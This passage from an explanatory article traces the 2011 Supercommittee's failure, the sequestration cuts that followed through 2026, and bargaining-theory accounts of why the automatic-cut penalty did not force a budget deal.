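| Quinnipiac, November 14–20 | 44% | 38% | – |
| Gallup, November 21 | 24% | 15% | 55% |

Republicans received more blame than Democrats in all three polls, but only by 6 to 10 percentage points, and neither party could be sure that the failure would hurt the other much more in 2012. CNN asked which party in Congress would be more responsible, so respondents could blame both only by volunteering that answer. Quinnipiac grouped Obama with the Democrats.

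Standard & Poor's, which had downgraded the government's credit in August, announced the same day that the failure did not affect its rating or outlook. It expected the act's caps on discretionary spending to stay in force and warned that pressure for another downgrade could build if Congress relaxed them. Moody's also left its rating unchanged. Fitch kept the top rating but lowered its outlook to negative a week later. The Dow Jones index fell 2.1 percent on November 21, before the official announcement. But investors also bought more Treasury bonds, pushing the ten-year yield down to 1.96 percent, so they evidently did not expect the committee's failure to cause a default.

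Buck McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that day that he would introduce a bill to prevent the defense cuts. McConnell supported the automatic cuts overall but challenged Obama to ensure that they did not weaken national security. Reid said he would oppose any attempt to reverse the automatic cuts without a balanced deficit plan.

Obama promised to veto "any effort to get rid of those automatic spending cuts" and said there would be "no easy off ramps on this one." He would accept a replacement only if it was balanced and saved at least $1.2 trillion. He pointed out that Congress still had "a year to figure it out."

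## The cuts take effect and are softened, 2012 to 2021

Congress spent most of 2012 on bills to replace the automatic cuts, but only one party could support each bill. Republicans concentrated on defense. McKeon's bill, and a similar one from McCain, Kyl and other Republican senators, would have paid for a one-year delay by not replacing some federal employees who left. In May the House passed a bill to replace the first year's defense cuts with cuts to domestic programs. On December 20 it narrowly passed another, with savings from food stamps, the 2010 health care law and the Dodd-Frank financial regulation law. The December bill would have left the automatic cuts to domestic agencies in place.

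Obama wanted to replace the automatic cuts with a plan that included new revenue. In a September 2012 report on the cuts, OMB listed two plans he had already proposed, one sent to the Supercommittee in September 2011 and the other in his budget for fiscal 2013. Each would have saved more than $4 trillion, counting the savings already in the Budget Control Act, and the budget proposed $2.50 in spending cuts for every $1 of new revenue. Each party was offering to replace the automatic cuts with something the other had refused in 2011.

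### The fiscal cliff

The Bush tax cuts and a temporary cut in payroll taxes were due to expire on December 31, 2012, and the President was due to order the spending cuts on January 2. The press called the combination the "fiscal cliff," and many economists expected it to cause a recession. The White House had counted on this timing in 2011, when it described the expiring tax cuts as a second source of pressure for a deal. Obama's reelection in November strengthened his position, because Republicans could no longer wait for a president who would extend all the tax cuts.

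Congress passed the American Taxpayer Relief Act on January 1, 2013, and Obama signed it the next day. It made the Bush tax rates permanent for most people but let the top rate rise on incomes above $400,000 for individuals and $450,000 for couples. The payroll tax cut lapsed. The law raised roughly $600 billion over ten years from high earners, well short of the nearly $1 trillion the White House had hoped for.

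The parties could settle the tax question because neither wanted the result of doing nothing. Income taxes would have risen for almost everyone, and Republicans could not prevent that without Obama's signature. Both sides wanted to protect most taxpayers, so they were largely arguing about an income threshold, on which they could easily compromise. Agreement also became easier once the old rates expired at midnight, because a Republican who voted for the bill was then voting to lower taxes compared with the law in force.

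The spending cuts offered no such midpoint. Replacing them meant finding about $1 trillion in other savings, which would have reopened the Supercommittee's whole dispute. A short delay was much cheaper. The act moved the order to March 1 and reduced the total for fiscal 2013 from $109.3 billion to $85.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033*, 2026). The $24 billion reduction was close to two-ninths of the original total, in line with the delay, which removed two of the nine months left in the fiscal year. Agencies never had to make up the difference, so the Congressional Research Service (2015) describes the first two months of cuts as canceled. The change to retirement accounts covered half the cost of the delay, and slightly lower spending caps for 2014 covered most of the rest.

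The act also separated the two deadlines the White House had wanted to keep together. Democrats no longer had an automatic tax increase to bargain with, and Republicans could say they had already accepted higher taxes.

In February, two former Supercommittee members, Van Hollen and Murray, each proposed replacing the 2013 cuts with savings and revenue, including a minimum tax on millionaires, an end to some oil companies' tax breaks and lower farm subsidies. Murray's plan, worth $110 billion, could not get 60 votes in the Senate. Leading House Republicans admitted that they could not pass their December bill again, because their party had lost seats in the election.

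### The order of March 1, 2013

Obama ordered the cuts on March 1. In its report to Congress that day, OMB called sequestration "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that "was never intended to be implemented." In *Issuance of the Sequestration Order Pursuant To Section 251A* (2013), Jeffrey Zients, OMB's deputy director for management, told agencies what percentage to cut from each category.

| Category | Cut | Approximate amount ($bn) |
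|---|---|---|
| Defense discretionary | 7.8% | 42.6 |
| Nondefense discretionary | 5.0% | 25.9 |
| Medicare | 2.0% | 11.4 |
| Other nondefense mandatory | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Defense mandatory | 7.9% | 0.05 |

The mandatory amounts are OMB's estimates. The discretionary amounts are what remains of each half of the $85.3 billion after subtracting them.

These percentages applied to a full year's funding, but agencies had only seven months left to save the money. Government Executive's *Agencies Detail How Sequestration Disrupted Government in 2013* (2014) put the effective cut over those months at 13 percent for defense and 9 percent for other programs.

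CBO (2013) expected the $85 billion in cuts to reduce actual spending by only $42 billion in fiscal 2013, because payments lag behind budget authority. It expected the reduction to reach $89 billion in fiscal 2014, when delayed savings from the first year would combine with the second year's cuts.

Congress could have canceled the order when the law funding the government came up for renewal before its March 27 expiration, but it did not. On March 6 the House voted 267 to 151 to extend funding through September with the cuts in place, though its bill gave the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs some freedom to adjust them.

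### How agencies coped

GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014) examined 23 federal agencies. Seven furloughed more than 770,000 employees without pay for one to seven days. Nineteen limited hiring, 19 reduced training and 20 reduced travel. Sixteen delayed or scaled back contracts or grants for their core work. Agencies also postponed computer and building projects, and reported providing less help with education, housing and nutrition and fewer research grants.

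The Labor Department estimated that the cuts would reduce emergency benefits for the long-term unemployed by 11 percent. A second report, also titled *2013 Sequestration* and published by GAO in May 2014, found that local housing authorities had provided rental assistance to about 41,000 fewer very low-income households.

Agencies softened the cuts by moving money within and between accounts and by spending balances left over from earlier years. GAO warned that these options might be more limited in the future. The damage was still greater than GAO had found after the small sequestration of fiscal 1990.

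Most agencies began planning in 2012 but put off decisions because they did not know whether the cuts would happen. Few officials had experience with sequestration, since the last one had been more than two decades earlier. Some could not tell whether money taken from user fees and trust funds was permanently lost or would be available again the following year. OMB did not publish its criteria for exempting programs until July 2014, after GAO recommended it.

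GAO could not quantify many of the cuts' effects because some grants went out late in the year, many programs had no current performance data, and other causes were hard to separate from the cuts. The count of 770,000 furloughed employees is therefore much firmer than any estimate of what the public lost.

### Relief for air travelers

Congress acted within a week when the cuts delayed flights. The Federal Aviation Administration began furloughing air traffic controllers on April 21, 2013, which soon caused delays across the country. On April 25 the Senate passed a bill, without objection, that let the agency move up to $253 million from airport construction grants into its operating budget. The House passed it the next day, 361 to 41, and the furloughs stopped.

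The bill let one agency protect a service by delaying construction, which the uniform percentage cuts had prevented. It did not add to federal spending or change the automatic cuts. Air travelers had advantages over other people affected by the cuts. They noticed the delays immediately and knew the cause, and many were influential, including members of Congress who fly home most weekends.

According to GAO's *2013 Sequestration* highlights, Congress later gave a few other programs extra funding. Most programs received none. Housing authorities, for example, had to wait for Congress to raise the spending caps in December, and some families went without assistance in the meantime.

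### The effect on output and jobs

In February 2013 CBO estimated that without the automatic cuts, economic growth would be 0.6 percentage points faster that year and the country would have about 750,000 more full-time jobs by the fourth quarter. It expected the tax increases that began in January to slow growth by about as much. The tax increases took more money out of the economy than the cuts did, but CBO expected each dollar of cuts to reduce output more. It estimated that all the deficit reduction under way would lower growth by about 1.5 percentage points, to 1.4 percent.

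In *How Eliminating the Automatic Spending Reductions Specified by the Budget Control Act* (2013), CBO estimated that canceling the cuts from August 2013 through the end of fiscal 2014 would raise GDP by 0.7 percent and employment by 900,000 in the third quarter of 2014. The ranges were 0.2 to 1.2 percent for GDP and 300,000 to 1.6 million for jobs. CBO's *Economic Effects in 2014 of Eliminating the Automatic Spending Reductions* estimated that canceling the cuts from the start of fiscal 2014 would raise GDP by an average of 0.5 percent and employment by an average of 600,000 over calendar 2014. The estimates differ mainly because the plans started at different times and CBO measured their effects over different periods.

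These are all forecasts comparing one policy with another, and nobody could observe the economy without the cuts. CBO also warned that canceling the cuts without replacing them would add to the debt and eventually reduce output and income. Its figures therefore support replacing the cuts with savings that began later more strongly than they support dropping them altogether.

### The four budget acts

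In December 2013 Murray, by then chairwoman of the Senate Budget Committee, reached an agreement with Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee. It raised the spending caps for 2014 and 2015 and included a list of small savings elsewhere to help pay for the increase. The two had less to agree on because they did not attempt the large bargain over taxes and benefits that the Supercommittee had sought. Congress followed the same approach three more times.

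The table combines the cap increases from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) with CBO's estimates of what Congress saved by prolonging the automatic cuts to mandatory programs.

| Budget act | Caps raised | Total increase ($bn) | Savings from changing the mandatory cuts ($bn) | Other offsets included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014 by $45bn, 2015 by $18bn | 63 | 28 | Airline fees; federal pension contributions |
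| 2015 | 2016 by $50bn, 2017 by $30bn | 80 | 14 | Sales from the federal oil reserve |
| 2018 | 2018 by $143bn, 2019 by $153bn | 296 | 35 | Customs fees; oil sales |
| 2019 | 2020 by $168bn, 2021 by $153bn | 321 | 39 | Customs fees |

The increases grew much faster than these savings. The extension of the mandatory cuts was worth about 45 percent of the increase in the caps in 2013, about 18 percent in 2015, and about 12 percent in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the caps limit the authority to spend, while the savings are reductions in actual payments over ten years. For 2015, comparing estimated payments on both sides gives the same result. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cites CBO's estimate that the higher caps would add $78.8 billion in spending.

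Even the offsets did not always last. The 2013 act reduced annual pension increases for military retirees under 62, but on February 14, 2014, seven weeks after the act became law, Congress exempted everyone who had joined the armed forces before 2014. The exemption law also added another year of cuts to mandatory spending, for fiscal 2024.

The even split between defense and domestic spending lasted longer. No law required Congress to maintain it when raising the caps, but some members insisted on it, and it became known as the parity principle. The acts of 2013 and 2015 raised both caps by essentially equal amounts. The 2018 act raised the defense cap for that year by $80 billion and the domestic cap by $63 billion, but Congress was now measuring parity from the original August 2011 caps, before the automatic reductions. Both caps ended up $26 billion above those levels. The increases in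 the 2019 act were not equal by either measure.

Because the cuts were split between defense and domestic programs, the parties could trade Republican support for more domestic spending for Democratic support for more military spending. The penalty's designers had hoped that the threat to defense would push Republicans to accept new taxes. Instead, it led them to accept higher domestic spending, which was a much smaller concession for both parties.

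### War funding outside the caps

Congress could also spend more without raising the caps, through the unlimited exception for emergencies and overseas military operations. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup* (2019) counted almost $1 trillion in spending outside the caps by March 2019. War funding since fiscal 2012 accounted for $723 billion of this.

That figure is nearly as large as the automatic reduction planned for discretionary spending from 2014 to 2021, but it is not the amount by which Congress evaded the caps. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan and elsewhere throughout these years, and Congress had intended from the start to leave war costs outside the caps. The exception did make the defense cap easier to meet, because the Pentagon could charge some expenses to either the regular budget or the war budget. The 2015 act set nonbinding targets for war funding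 in 2016 and 2017, so negotiators evidently saw this money as part of the same bargain.

The exception helped defense more than domestic programs. In every year from 2012 to 2017, and again in 2019, more defense than nondefense spending fell outside the caps. Congress also created smaller exceptions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some money for medical research and opioid treatment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits*.

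### How much of the reduction survived

Comparing the caps that finally applied with the original caps of August 2011 and the reduced caps of January 2012 gives a simple estimate of the share of the planned reduction that Congress left in place.

| Fiscal years | Planned automatic reduction ($bn) | Final caps compared with August 2011 caps |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | 368 | $229bn lower |
| 2018–2021 | 357 | $260bn higher |
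| All eight years | 725 | $31bn higher |

Congress kept about 62 percent of the planned reduction from 2014 to 2017 and none of it after that. By 2018 Congress was allowing itself to spend more than it could have if the Supercommittee had succeeded and averted the penalty.

In fiscal 2013, agencies lost money through sequestration rather than a lower cap. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply a planned cut of about $97 billion to discretionary programs that year, and the March order canceled about $68 billion. Including the later years, the planned reduction was roughly $820 billion, of which about $300 billion, or 36 percent, took effect by 2017. Later caps exceeded the original ones by $260 billion, and subtracting that amount leaves less than $40 billion, or about 5 percent of the planned reduction.

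The 36 percent figure is a better measure of how much the penalty hurt, because an agency that lost money in 2013 did not get it back when Congress was generous in 2019. The 5 percent figure is better for measuring the effect on the debt. Both figures leave out spending outside the caps and assume that Congress would have kept to the August 2011 caps if the committee had succeeded, which is far from certain.

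The mandatory cuts remained almost intact. In 2011 CBO had expected the penalty to cut Medicare by $123 billion and other nondefense mandatory programs by $47 billion through 2021. The cuts listed in OMB's annual reports for those years total about $117 billion for Medicare and a few small health programs, and $48 billion for the others. The actual Medicare total was lower because Congress suspended that cut during the COVID-19 pandemic.

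### Extending the cuts to pay for relief

The cuts to discretionary and mandatory spending played out differently partly because of how Congress works. Congress has to pass appropriations every year, so the caps caused a new confrontation each time they became too tight. Cuts to mandatory programs continue unless Congress passes a law to stop them, and they also became a useful source of savings.

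CBO usually estimates a bill's cost over about ten years. The original mandatory cuts would have ended in 2021, so a law passed in 2013 could extend them to 2022 and 2023 and count the savings against higher spending in 2014 and 2015. Cuts meant to force an agreement on the deficit thus helped finance higher spending. Two years later, the ten-year period included another year to which the cuts could be extended. Congress extended them ten times between 2013 and early 2026, sometimes for Medicare alone.

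Congress also made Medicare savings look larger by changing their timing. Each fiscal year's Medicare cut starts in April and lasts twelve months, so half of it falls in the following fiscal year. In April 2014 Congress changed the cut for fiscal 2024 from 2 percent throughout to 4 percent for the first six months and nothing for the last six. The average rate stayed the same, but all the savings now fell before the end of the ten-year period. CBO counted $4.9 billion in savings from the change.

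Doctors and hospitals never had to absorb the 4 percent cut in Medicare payments. In 2015 Congress restored the 2 percent rate for fiscal 2024 and moved the 4 percent rate to 2025. It then postponed the 4 percent rate several more times, always before it could take effect.

The largest interruption came during the pandemic, when Congress suspended the cut in Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors from May 2020 through March 2022. It then set the cut at 1 percent for three months before restoring the usual rate. The law that began the suspension also extended the mandatory cuts through 2030. CBO estimated that the suspension would cost $8 billion and the extension would save $26 billion.

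### The cuts still running in 2026

The caps expired at the end of fiscal 2021, but the mandatory cuts continue through 2032 for most of the affected programs and into 2033 for Medicare, according to the White House (2026). Since 2022 they have used fixed percentages based on the final year of the original formula. For fiscal 2027, OMB (2026) estimates the following reductions:

| Category | Cut | Amount ($bn) |
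|---|---|---|
| Medicare and certain other health programs | 2.0% | 27.4 |
| Other nondefense mandatory programs | 5.7% | 7.9 |
| Defense mandatory programs | 8.3% | 2.9 |

Most of these cuts began on October 1, 2026. Medicare's will begin on April 1, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026), and the fiscal 2026 cut of 2 percent remains in force until then.

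The total of $38.2 billion is more than twice the $16.8 billion that mandatory programs lost in 2013, mostly because Medicare has grown. The cuts affect 260 accounts. Outside Medicare, the largest include $1.5 billion from the fund that pays for farm support and $1.0 billion from subsidies that lower patients' costs under private health insurance. Nearly all of the defense amount comes from one payment into the military retirement fund. Students pay slightly higher fees on federal loans because the law raises the fees by 5.7 percent, so a 1 percent fee becomes 1.057 percent.

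About three-quarters of mandatory spending remains exempt. Since 2011 Congress has exempted more programs, including its new funds for semiconductor manufacturing. Under current law, the rates will fall by about half in 2032, to 4.0 percent for defense and 2.8 percent for other nondefense programs. The last cut will apply only to Medicare, for five months of its fiscal 2033 order.

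## Why the penalty did not produce a deal

Most members of both parties disliked the automatic cuts, yet the Supercommittee could not agree on a bill to prevent them. A simple bargaining model helps to sort out the possible reasons. A party that must accept or refuse a proposed deal compares it with what will follow a refusal. It accepts if

*V* − *C* > *δ* × [*q* × *F* + (1 − *q*) × *S*]

Here *V* is the value the party places on the deal, and *C* is the political damage from conceding, such as a primary challenge. *F* is the value of the full penalty and *S* the value of a softened one, both usually negative. *q* is the probability that Congress lets the full penalty stand. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a future penalty.

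Suppose, for illustration, that the deal is worth −2 to a party and that conceding lowers that by another 4, so accepting is worth −6. If the party refuses, it later faces either the full penalty, worth −10, or a softened one, worth −2, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.8, refusing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × −2) = −4.8. That is better than −6, so the party refuses, even though the full penalty would be much worse for it than the deal. The other rows of the table change these assumptions.

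| Illustrative case | Accepting | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of softening, delayed penalty | −6 | −4.8 | Refuse |
| Even odds, no delay | −6 | −6 | Indifferent |
| Full penalty certain, but delayed | −6 | −8 | Accept |
| Full penalty certain and immediate | −6 | −10 | Accept |
| Certain and immediate, but worth only −3 | −6 | −3 | Refuse |
| Delayed penalty, twice as harsh but half as likely to stand | −6 | −5.2 | Refuse |

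In this example, doubt about the penalty matters more than delay. If the party is certain the full penalty will survive, it accepts the deal despite the delay. If the full penalty has only an even chance of surviving, removing the delay just makes the party indifferent between accepting and refusing. With the delay, the party accepts once it thinks the full penalty has a better than 69 percent chance of surviving. With other numbers, delay could matter more.

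The last row is relevant to Gramm's advice to make the cuts so harsh that Congress would do anything to avoid them. If Congress is also more likely to cancel harsher cuts, making them harsher may achieve nothing.

A Supercommittee deal had to pass this test for at least one member of each party. The party that minds the penalty less has the stronger bargaining position. If that party values the full penalty at only −3, it will hold out for a deal worth more than +1 before the cost of conceding, and the other party will have to offer one.

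### Delay and the chance of repeal

The automatic cuts were due more than 13 months after the committee's deadline. Gleckman, in *Five Reasons Why the Deficit Super Committee Failed*, compared this to telling a teenager in 2011 that if she skipped her homework that night, she would be grounded in 2013. Eric Ueland, a former chief of staff to a Senate Republican leader, told Schatz, a reporter at CQ Weekly, that under the budget laws of the 1980s and 1990s, by contrast, cuts immediately followed a missed target. That was true in 1987, when Reagan's final sequestration order came out on the same day as the deal that replaced it.

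Delay would have mattered less if legislators had been sure that the cuts would come. But some of them started looking for ways to avoid the cuts as soon as the law passed. Thurber's list of these ideas includes abolishing the committee before it finished, repealing the cuts if it failed, and overestimating the savings in any deal.

In *How Arms Controllers Would Reach a Budget Agreement*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Butler (2012) explained why such a threat is hard to believe. A country threatens nuclear retaliation against an enemy, whereas a legislature that carried out a threat against its own programs after talks had failed would only hurt itself, so it has every reason to back down. Butler concluded that only a real danger outside lawmakers' control, such as a loss of confidence among foreign lenders, forces them to act.

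When Butler wrote in August 2012, many observers expected Congress to roll back most of the cuts, but the cuts took effect in March 2013. His comparison overlooks that the penalty was automatic, so the cuts could begin without anyone acting. To stop them, the House, the Senate and Obama had to agree either to replace the cuts or to cancel them without a replacement, and they could not agree on either.

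Butler was closer to the truth about the following years. About 36 percent of the planned reduction in discretionary spending took effect by 2017, and higher caps in the next four years offset most of that. So anyone in 2011 who expected a softer penalty was right, but it is less certain that the committee's members expected one. Butler inferred their beliefs from their failure to agree, which is what he was trying to explain. According to Schatz, Boehner warned members that the threat was real and that the cuts would be hard to change.

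The delay before the cuts took effect cannot explain the whole failure either. By February 2013 the cuts were only weeks away, and the parties still did not agree on a replacement. This suggests that the same penalty might have failed in 2011 even if it had been immediate, although the comparison is imperfect because by 2013 the parties had just settled their dispute over the Bush tax cuts and could no longer trade concessions on them.

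### Politicians who preferred the cuts

Some politicians thought the cuts were better than any likely deal. Two days before the committee gave up, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, said on CNN that sequestration might be "our only way we will get any kind of cuts." On the left, Nancy Altman of the Strengthen Social Security Campaign called the committee's failure a victory for democracy. Schatz reported that many interest groups came to think during the talks that the automatic cuts "weren't so bad."

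Louk and Gamage (2014) pointed out in *Preventing Government Shutdowns* that the cuts also gave each party something to boast about. Republicans could tell conservative voters that they had reduced spending, while Democrats could tell liberals that they had protected social programs and made the Pentagon share the cuts.

Neither Paul nor Altman was on the committee, so their views are weak evidence about its members. House Republicans' later actions are more informative. In 2012 they passed two bills to replace the defense cuts with domestic cuts but none that used new taxes, and in March 2013 they let the defense cuts begin. By then, they evidently preferred those cuts to a tax increase.

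The Republicans' refusal to raise taxes has two possible explanations. They may have found the full penalty only mildly bad, or they may have found it very bad but expected relief later. They eventually got relief for defense in exchange for higher domestic spending, which makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

The people who suffered most from the cuts had little power to prevent them. Louk and Gamage make the same objection to government shutdowns, which hurt citizens and public employees while legislators often face no direct consequences. They acknowledge that voters may eventually punish legislators, but doubt that this has much effect. When sequestration caused flight delays that inconvenienced members of Congress, Congress quickly stopped them, but it gave most other programs no such relief.

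Louk and Gamage would aim a forcing device at the politicians themselves, but the options they examine all have drawbacks:

- Withholding legislators' pay might not hurt enough. The median net worth of members of Congress in 2010 was $878,500 for Democrats and $957,500 for Republicans.
- Since 1959 Washington State has made it a misdemeanor for legislators to miss their budget deadline. They have missed it three times, and the state has never enforced the penalty.
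- West Virginia extends its legislative session when the budget is late and lets legislators consider nothing else. This puts pressure only on those who have other bills they want to pass.

### Public pledges

All six Republicans on the committee had promised in public not to raise taxes. Gleckman thought this was "almost certainly the biggest single factor" in the failure. In the illustrative example, the party would have accepted the deal if its loss from conceding had been below 2.8 rather than 4.

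*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoglu and Tarar 2005) models how such promises affect negotiations. A negotiator who has promised supporters a certain result will suffer politically for accepting less. The promise helps in bargaining because the other side knows the negotiator cannot easily give way. But if accepting less would hurt both negotiators about equally, each has an incentive to make a public demand whatever the other does. Their demands are then incompatible, and both are worse off than if neither had made one.

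*Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, a later paper by the same authors, applies the idea to international crises. When both sides use public commitments to gain leverage, war becomes possible even if each side knows exactly how strong and determined the other is. Both papers offer a reason to negotiate in secret.

The Supercommittee fits this theory only partly. Its members did most of their bargaining in private, but the Republicans had already signed the pledge, so secrecy could not remove the political damage of breaking it. Leaks also exposed some of the offers. The pledge was a standing promise to voters, not one Republicans had made to gain leverage in these talks. The Democrats had signed nothing comparable, so it is harder to say what commitment they would have been breaking.

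Toomey's offer showed that the anti-tax pledge made compromise difficult but not impossible. The tax deal of January 2013 showed this more clearly. The Bush tax cuts had expired, so taxes would have stayed higher without a deal, which made a higher top rate easier for Republicans to accept.

### The election and the expiring tax cuts

Both parties could hope to bargain from a better position after the 2012 election. McManus writes in *The super committee that wasn't* that Republicans thought they might soon control the House, the Senate and the presidency, so they saw little reason to accept tax increases in 2011. Many Democrats feared that agreeing to deep Medicare cuts would cost them the Senate and their chance of winning the House. They also expected to gain leverage when the Bush tax cuts expired, which worried Republicans more than Democrats.

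Two parties can fail to reach a deal when both expect to win the next election. Suppose they are dividing benefits worth 10, and whoever wins the election will get them all. If each party thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 6 by waiting. No division of 10 gives both of them 6, so they will agree now only if waiting would reduce their combined expected benefits by at least 2.

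In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz analyze negotiators who know their current bargaining power but are optimistic about gaining more. Such negotiators delay an agreement if they expect bargaining power to become more durable, as it does after an election, when the winner can expect to hold office for years. Simsek and Yildiz also find that a deadline can cause gridlock before it arrives, so a deadline meant to force a deal can delay one.

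Ortner (2017), in *A theory of political gridlock*, finds that gridlock may arise when an election is near and the parties are about equally popular. In November 2011 the election was almost a year away, while the 1990 budget agreement came about five weeks before one. But the 1990 election was a midterm, so it could not change which president would sign the next tax bill.

Congress passed its tax deal less than two months after the 2012 election, so the election had probably been delaying that part of the bargain. But the tax cuts were due to expire at the same time, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. The election was not the only obstacle to replacing the spending cuts, since the parties failed to do that even after it was over.

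### Absent leaders and the distance between the parties

Thurber lists weak leadership by Obama and the congressional leaders among the main reasons for the failure. He suggests they may have stayed out because they thought the committee would do better alone, did not want a deal, or hoped to benefit in 2012 by blaming the other party. They may also have tried to influence the committee in private without success.

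Schatz found that the leaders differed in how strongly they backed the committee. Boehner was perhaps its greatest champion, at least in public. McConnell kept his distance, and a Republican aide explained that McConnell had been more realistic about the tax increases Democrats would demand. Obama's approval ratings had fallen during the debt-limit standoff, and the White House was wary of getting involved again.

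If the leaders stayed away because they expected the talks to fail, the disagreement partly caused their absence. The size of the bargain seems to have mattered more than the rank of the negotiators. Obama and Boehner negotiated directly in July 2011 and still could not agree on taxes and benefits, while Murray and Ryan, as chairs of the two Budget Committees, reached a smaller deal in 2013.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University, blamed polarization. She told Schatz that the parties were too far apart to reach even a simple majority. She also thought that protecting the bill from a filibuster might have raised the stakes too much, because opponents could no longer count on blocking it. Hensarling, the Republican co-chair, wrote that the two sides had "dramatically competing visions" of what government should do. The public was divided too. In a National Journal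 survey, 49 percent preferred a Democratic plan with tax increases on wealthier Americans, and 44 percent preferred a Republican plan with spending cuts alone.

The committee's November offers contained equal program cuts and differed fairly little on revenue, but the two sides still disagreed about tax rates and Medicare. Schatz thought it was unclear whether any Republican tax offer would have satisfied the Democrats, or whether Republicans would always have asked for more benefit cuts than Democrats could accept.

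The distance between the parties and the weakness of the penalty are also closely related explanations, because whether an acceptable deal exists depends on what each party would get without one. If the penalty were worse for both, each would accept some deals it would otherwise refuse. A gap that looks purely ideological may therefore partly reflect a mild penalty.

The debt-limit standoff in the summer of 2011 suggests, though, that even harsher threats have a limited effect. The danger of default did not make the parties agree on taxes and benefits. They made a smaller deal that postponed both questions.

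### Whether failure was predestined

Thurber went further than most analysts and wrote that the Supercommittee "was predestined to fail." In his view, Congress created it to buy time until after the 2012 election, and the long delay before the cuts showed that Congress did not really want to force a decision. He noted that Congress and presidents had set up more than a dozen panels on fiscal problems in seventy years and had ignored or postponed most of the recommendations. He argued that members of Congress do not like to give up control of the budget unless the country faces a clear crisis.

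Gleckman had likewise called the committee "doomed from the start" in November 2011. But the two should not count as independent sources, because Thurber's article follows Gleckman's closely and sometimes repeats his wording. Both articles also give the automatic cuts as $1.5 trillion, the committee's savings goal, instead of the $1.2 trillion set by law.

Failure was likely, but the evidence does not show that it was inevitable. Thurber thought that Democrats might have accepted benefit cuts in exchange for some new revenue if Obama had given them enough political cover. Feehery, who had worked for House Republican leaders for 15 years, admitted in The Hill's *The supercommittee fails* that he had expected the committee to succeed. Voters were more skeptical, predicting failure by almost three to one in a Quinnipiac poll taken shortly before the deadline.

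Comparing the Supercommittee with other budget deadlines helps to narrow down the explanations.

| Negotiation | What would follow without a deal | How soon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1987 | Cuts of 8.5% to 10.5% | At once | Two-year savings plan |
| Autumn 1990 | Cuts of about a third | Within weeks | Five-year deal with new taxes |
| July 2011 | Possible default | Within days | Spending caps and the Supercommittee |
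| November 2011 | Automatic spending cuts | 13 months | No deal |
| January 2013 (taxes) | Higher income taxes for almost everyone | At once | Deal on tax rates |
| February 2013 (spending) | Automatic spending cuts | Within weeks | No deal |

Negotiators failed to reach a deal in the only case with a long-delayed penalty, but they also failed in one with an immediate penalty. The two negotiations of early 2013 are the most useful to compare because they took place within weeks of each other and involved many of the same people. In the tax negotiation, doing nothing would have produced the result Republicans most wanted to avoid, and they made a concession. They let the spending cuts take effect, which would reduce the size of government without a tax increase. This suggests that whom a penalty hurts can matter more than how soon it takes effect.

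This is still only suggestive, because the tax dispute was also easier to settle by compromise. The earlier negotiations differed in even more ways, including the size of the deficit and how polarized the parties were.

The penalty did not produce a deal under the conditions of 2011, but the case cannot show which change would have been enough. An earlier start date, an automatic tax increase or a different point in the election cycle might each have helped, but Congress tried none of them with this committee.

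### The cuts as a fail-safe

Portman, a Republican on the committee, thought the threat of automatic cuts had made its job harder. Krawzak reported that he considered the cuts important for showing financial markets that deficit reduction would happen. But for the same reason, they made it easier to avoid the harder decisions on taxes and mandatory spending.

The bargaining model above leaves this out because it treats the penalty as purely harmful. If failure without a penalty meant no deficit reduction, a party that feared the bond market's reaction might value that outcome at −7 and so accept the deal at −6. The automatic cuts would reassure investors, so failure would lead only to the uncertain penalty, worth −4.8. In this invented case, adding the penalty makes the party refuse a deal it would otherwise have accepted.

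Some evidence supports Portman. Standard & Poor's did not lower its rating of U.S. debt after the supercommittee failed, and Schatz reported that people came to see the automatic cuts as a fail-safe that would calm the bond markets.

But the markets might not have put much pressure on Congress anyway. Feehery recalled in The Hill that bond markets had pushed Presidents Bush and Clinton into painful budget deals in the early 1990s. In 2011 the euro crisis made US debt look safe by comparison. The Simpson-Bowles commission had also failed a year earlier with no automatic cuts to fall back on. So removing the penalty probably would not have produced a deal, even if Portman was right about how it affected the talks.

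If the cuts were a fail-safe, they could succeed even though the committee failed. Schatz wrote in 2011 that the law "has worked" so far, because it had scheduled $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction, perhaps more than Congress could have agreed on otherwise. McConnell welcomed the same result. That judgment was reasonable at the time, but it depended on Congress not changing the cuts.

The discretionary cuts saved money at first, but the higher caps of 2018 to 2021 offset most of those savings. The cuts to Medicare and other mandatory programs lasted and totaled about $165 billion outside defense through 2021. The penalty modestly reduced the deficit, mostly through these mandatory programs, even though it had protected them more than any other part of the budget.

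### Default budgets

Louk and Gamage would judge automatic cuts by a different standard. They note that on most subjects the old law stays in force when legislators cannot agree, but annual appropriations expire, so a deadlock shuts down part of the government. They compare recent budget talks to a game of chicken, in which two rigid coalitions threaten each other and each waits for the other to give way. They propose a default budget that would take effect automatically until legislators pass a new one.

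Wisconsin and Rhode Island have something close to this, since the previous budget continues if the legislature misses its deadline. Wisconsin's legislature has often been late, but it has always passed a new budget eventually. Its longest delay, in 1971, ran from the June 30 deadline to November 4. Rhode Island has had its rule since 1935 and had missed its deadline only twice when Louk and Gamage wrote, both times by about two weeks.

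Sequestration has been described as a partial default budget, which lets both parties know what will happen if they fail to agree and reduces the advantage of threatening to walk away. A default budget should make failure tolerable, which is nearly the opposite of what a forcing device should do. Congress wanted the 2011 cuts both to guarantee savings and to frighten the negotiators, but anything that made the cuts easier to live with also weakened the pressure to reach a deal.

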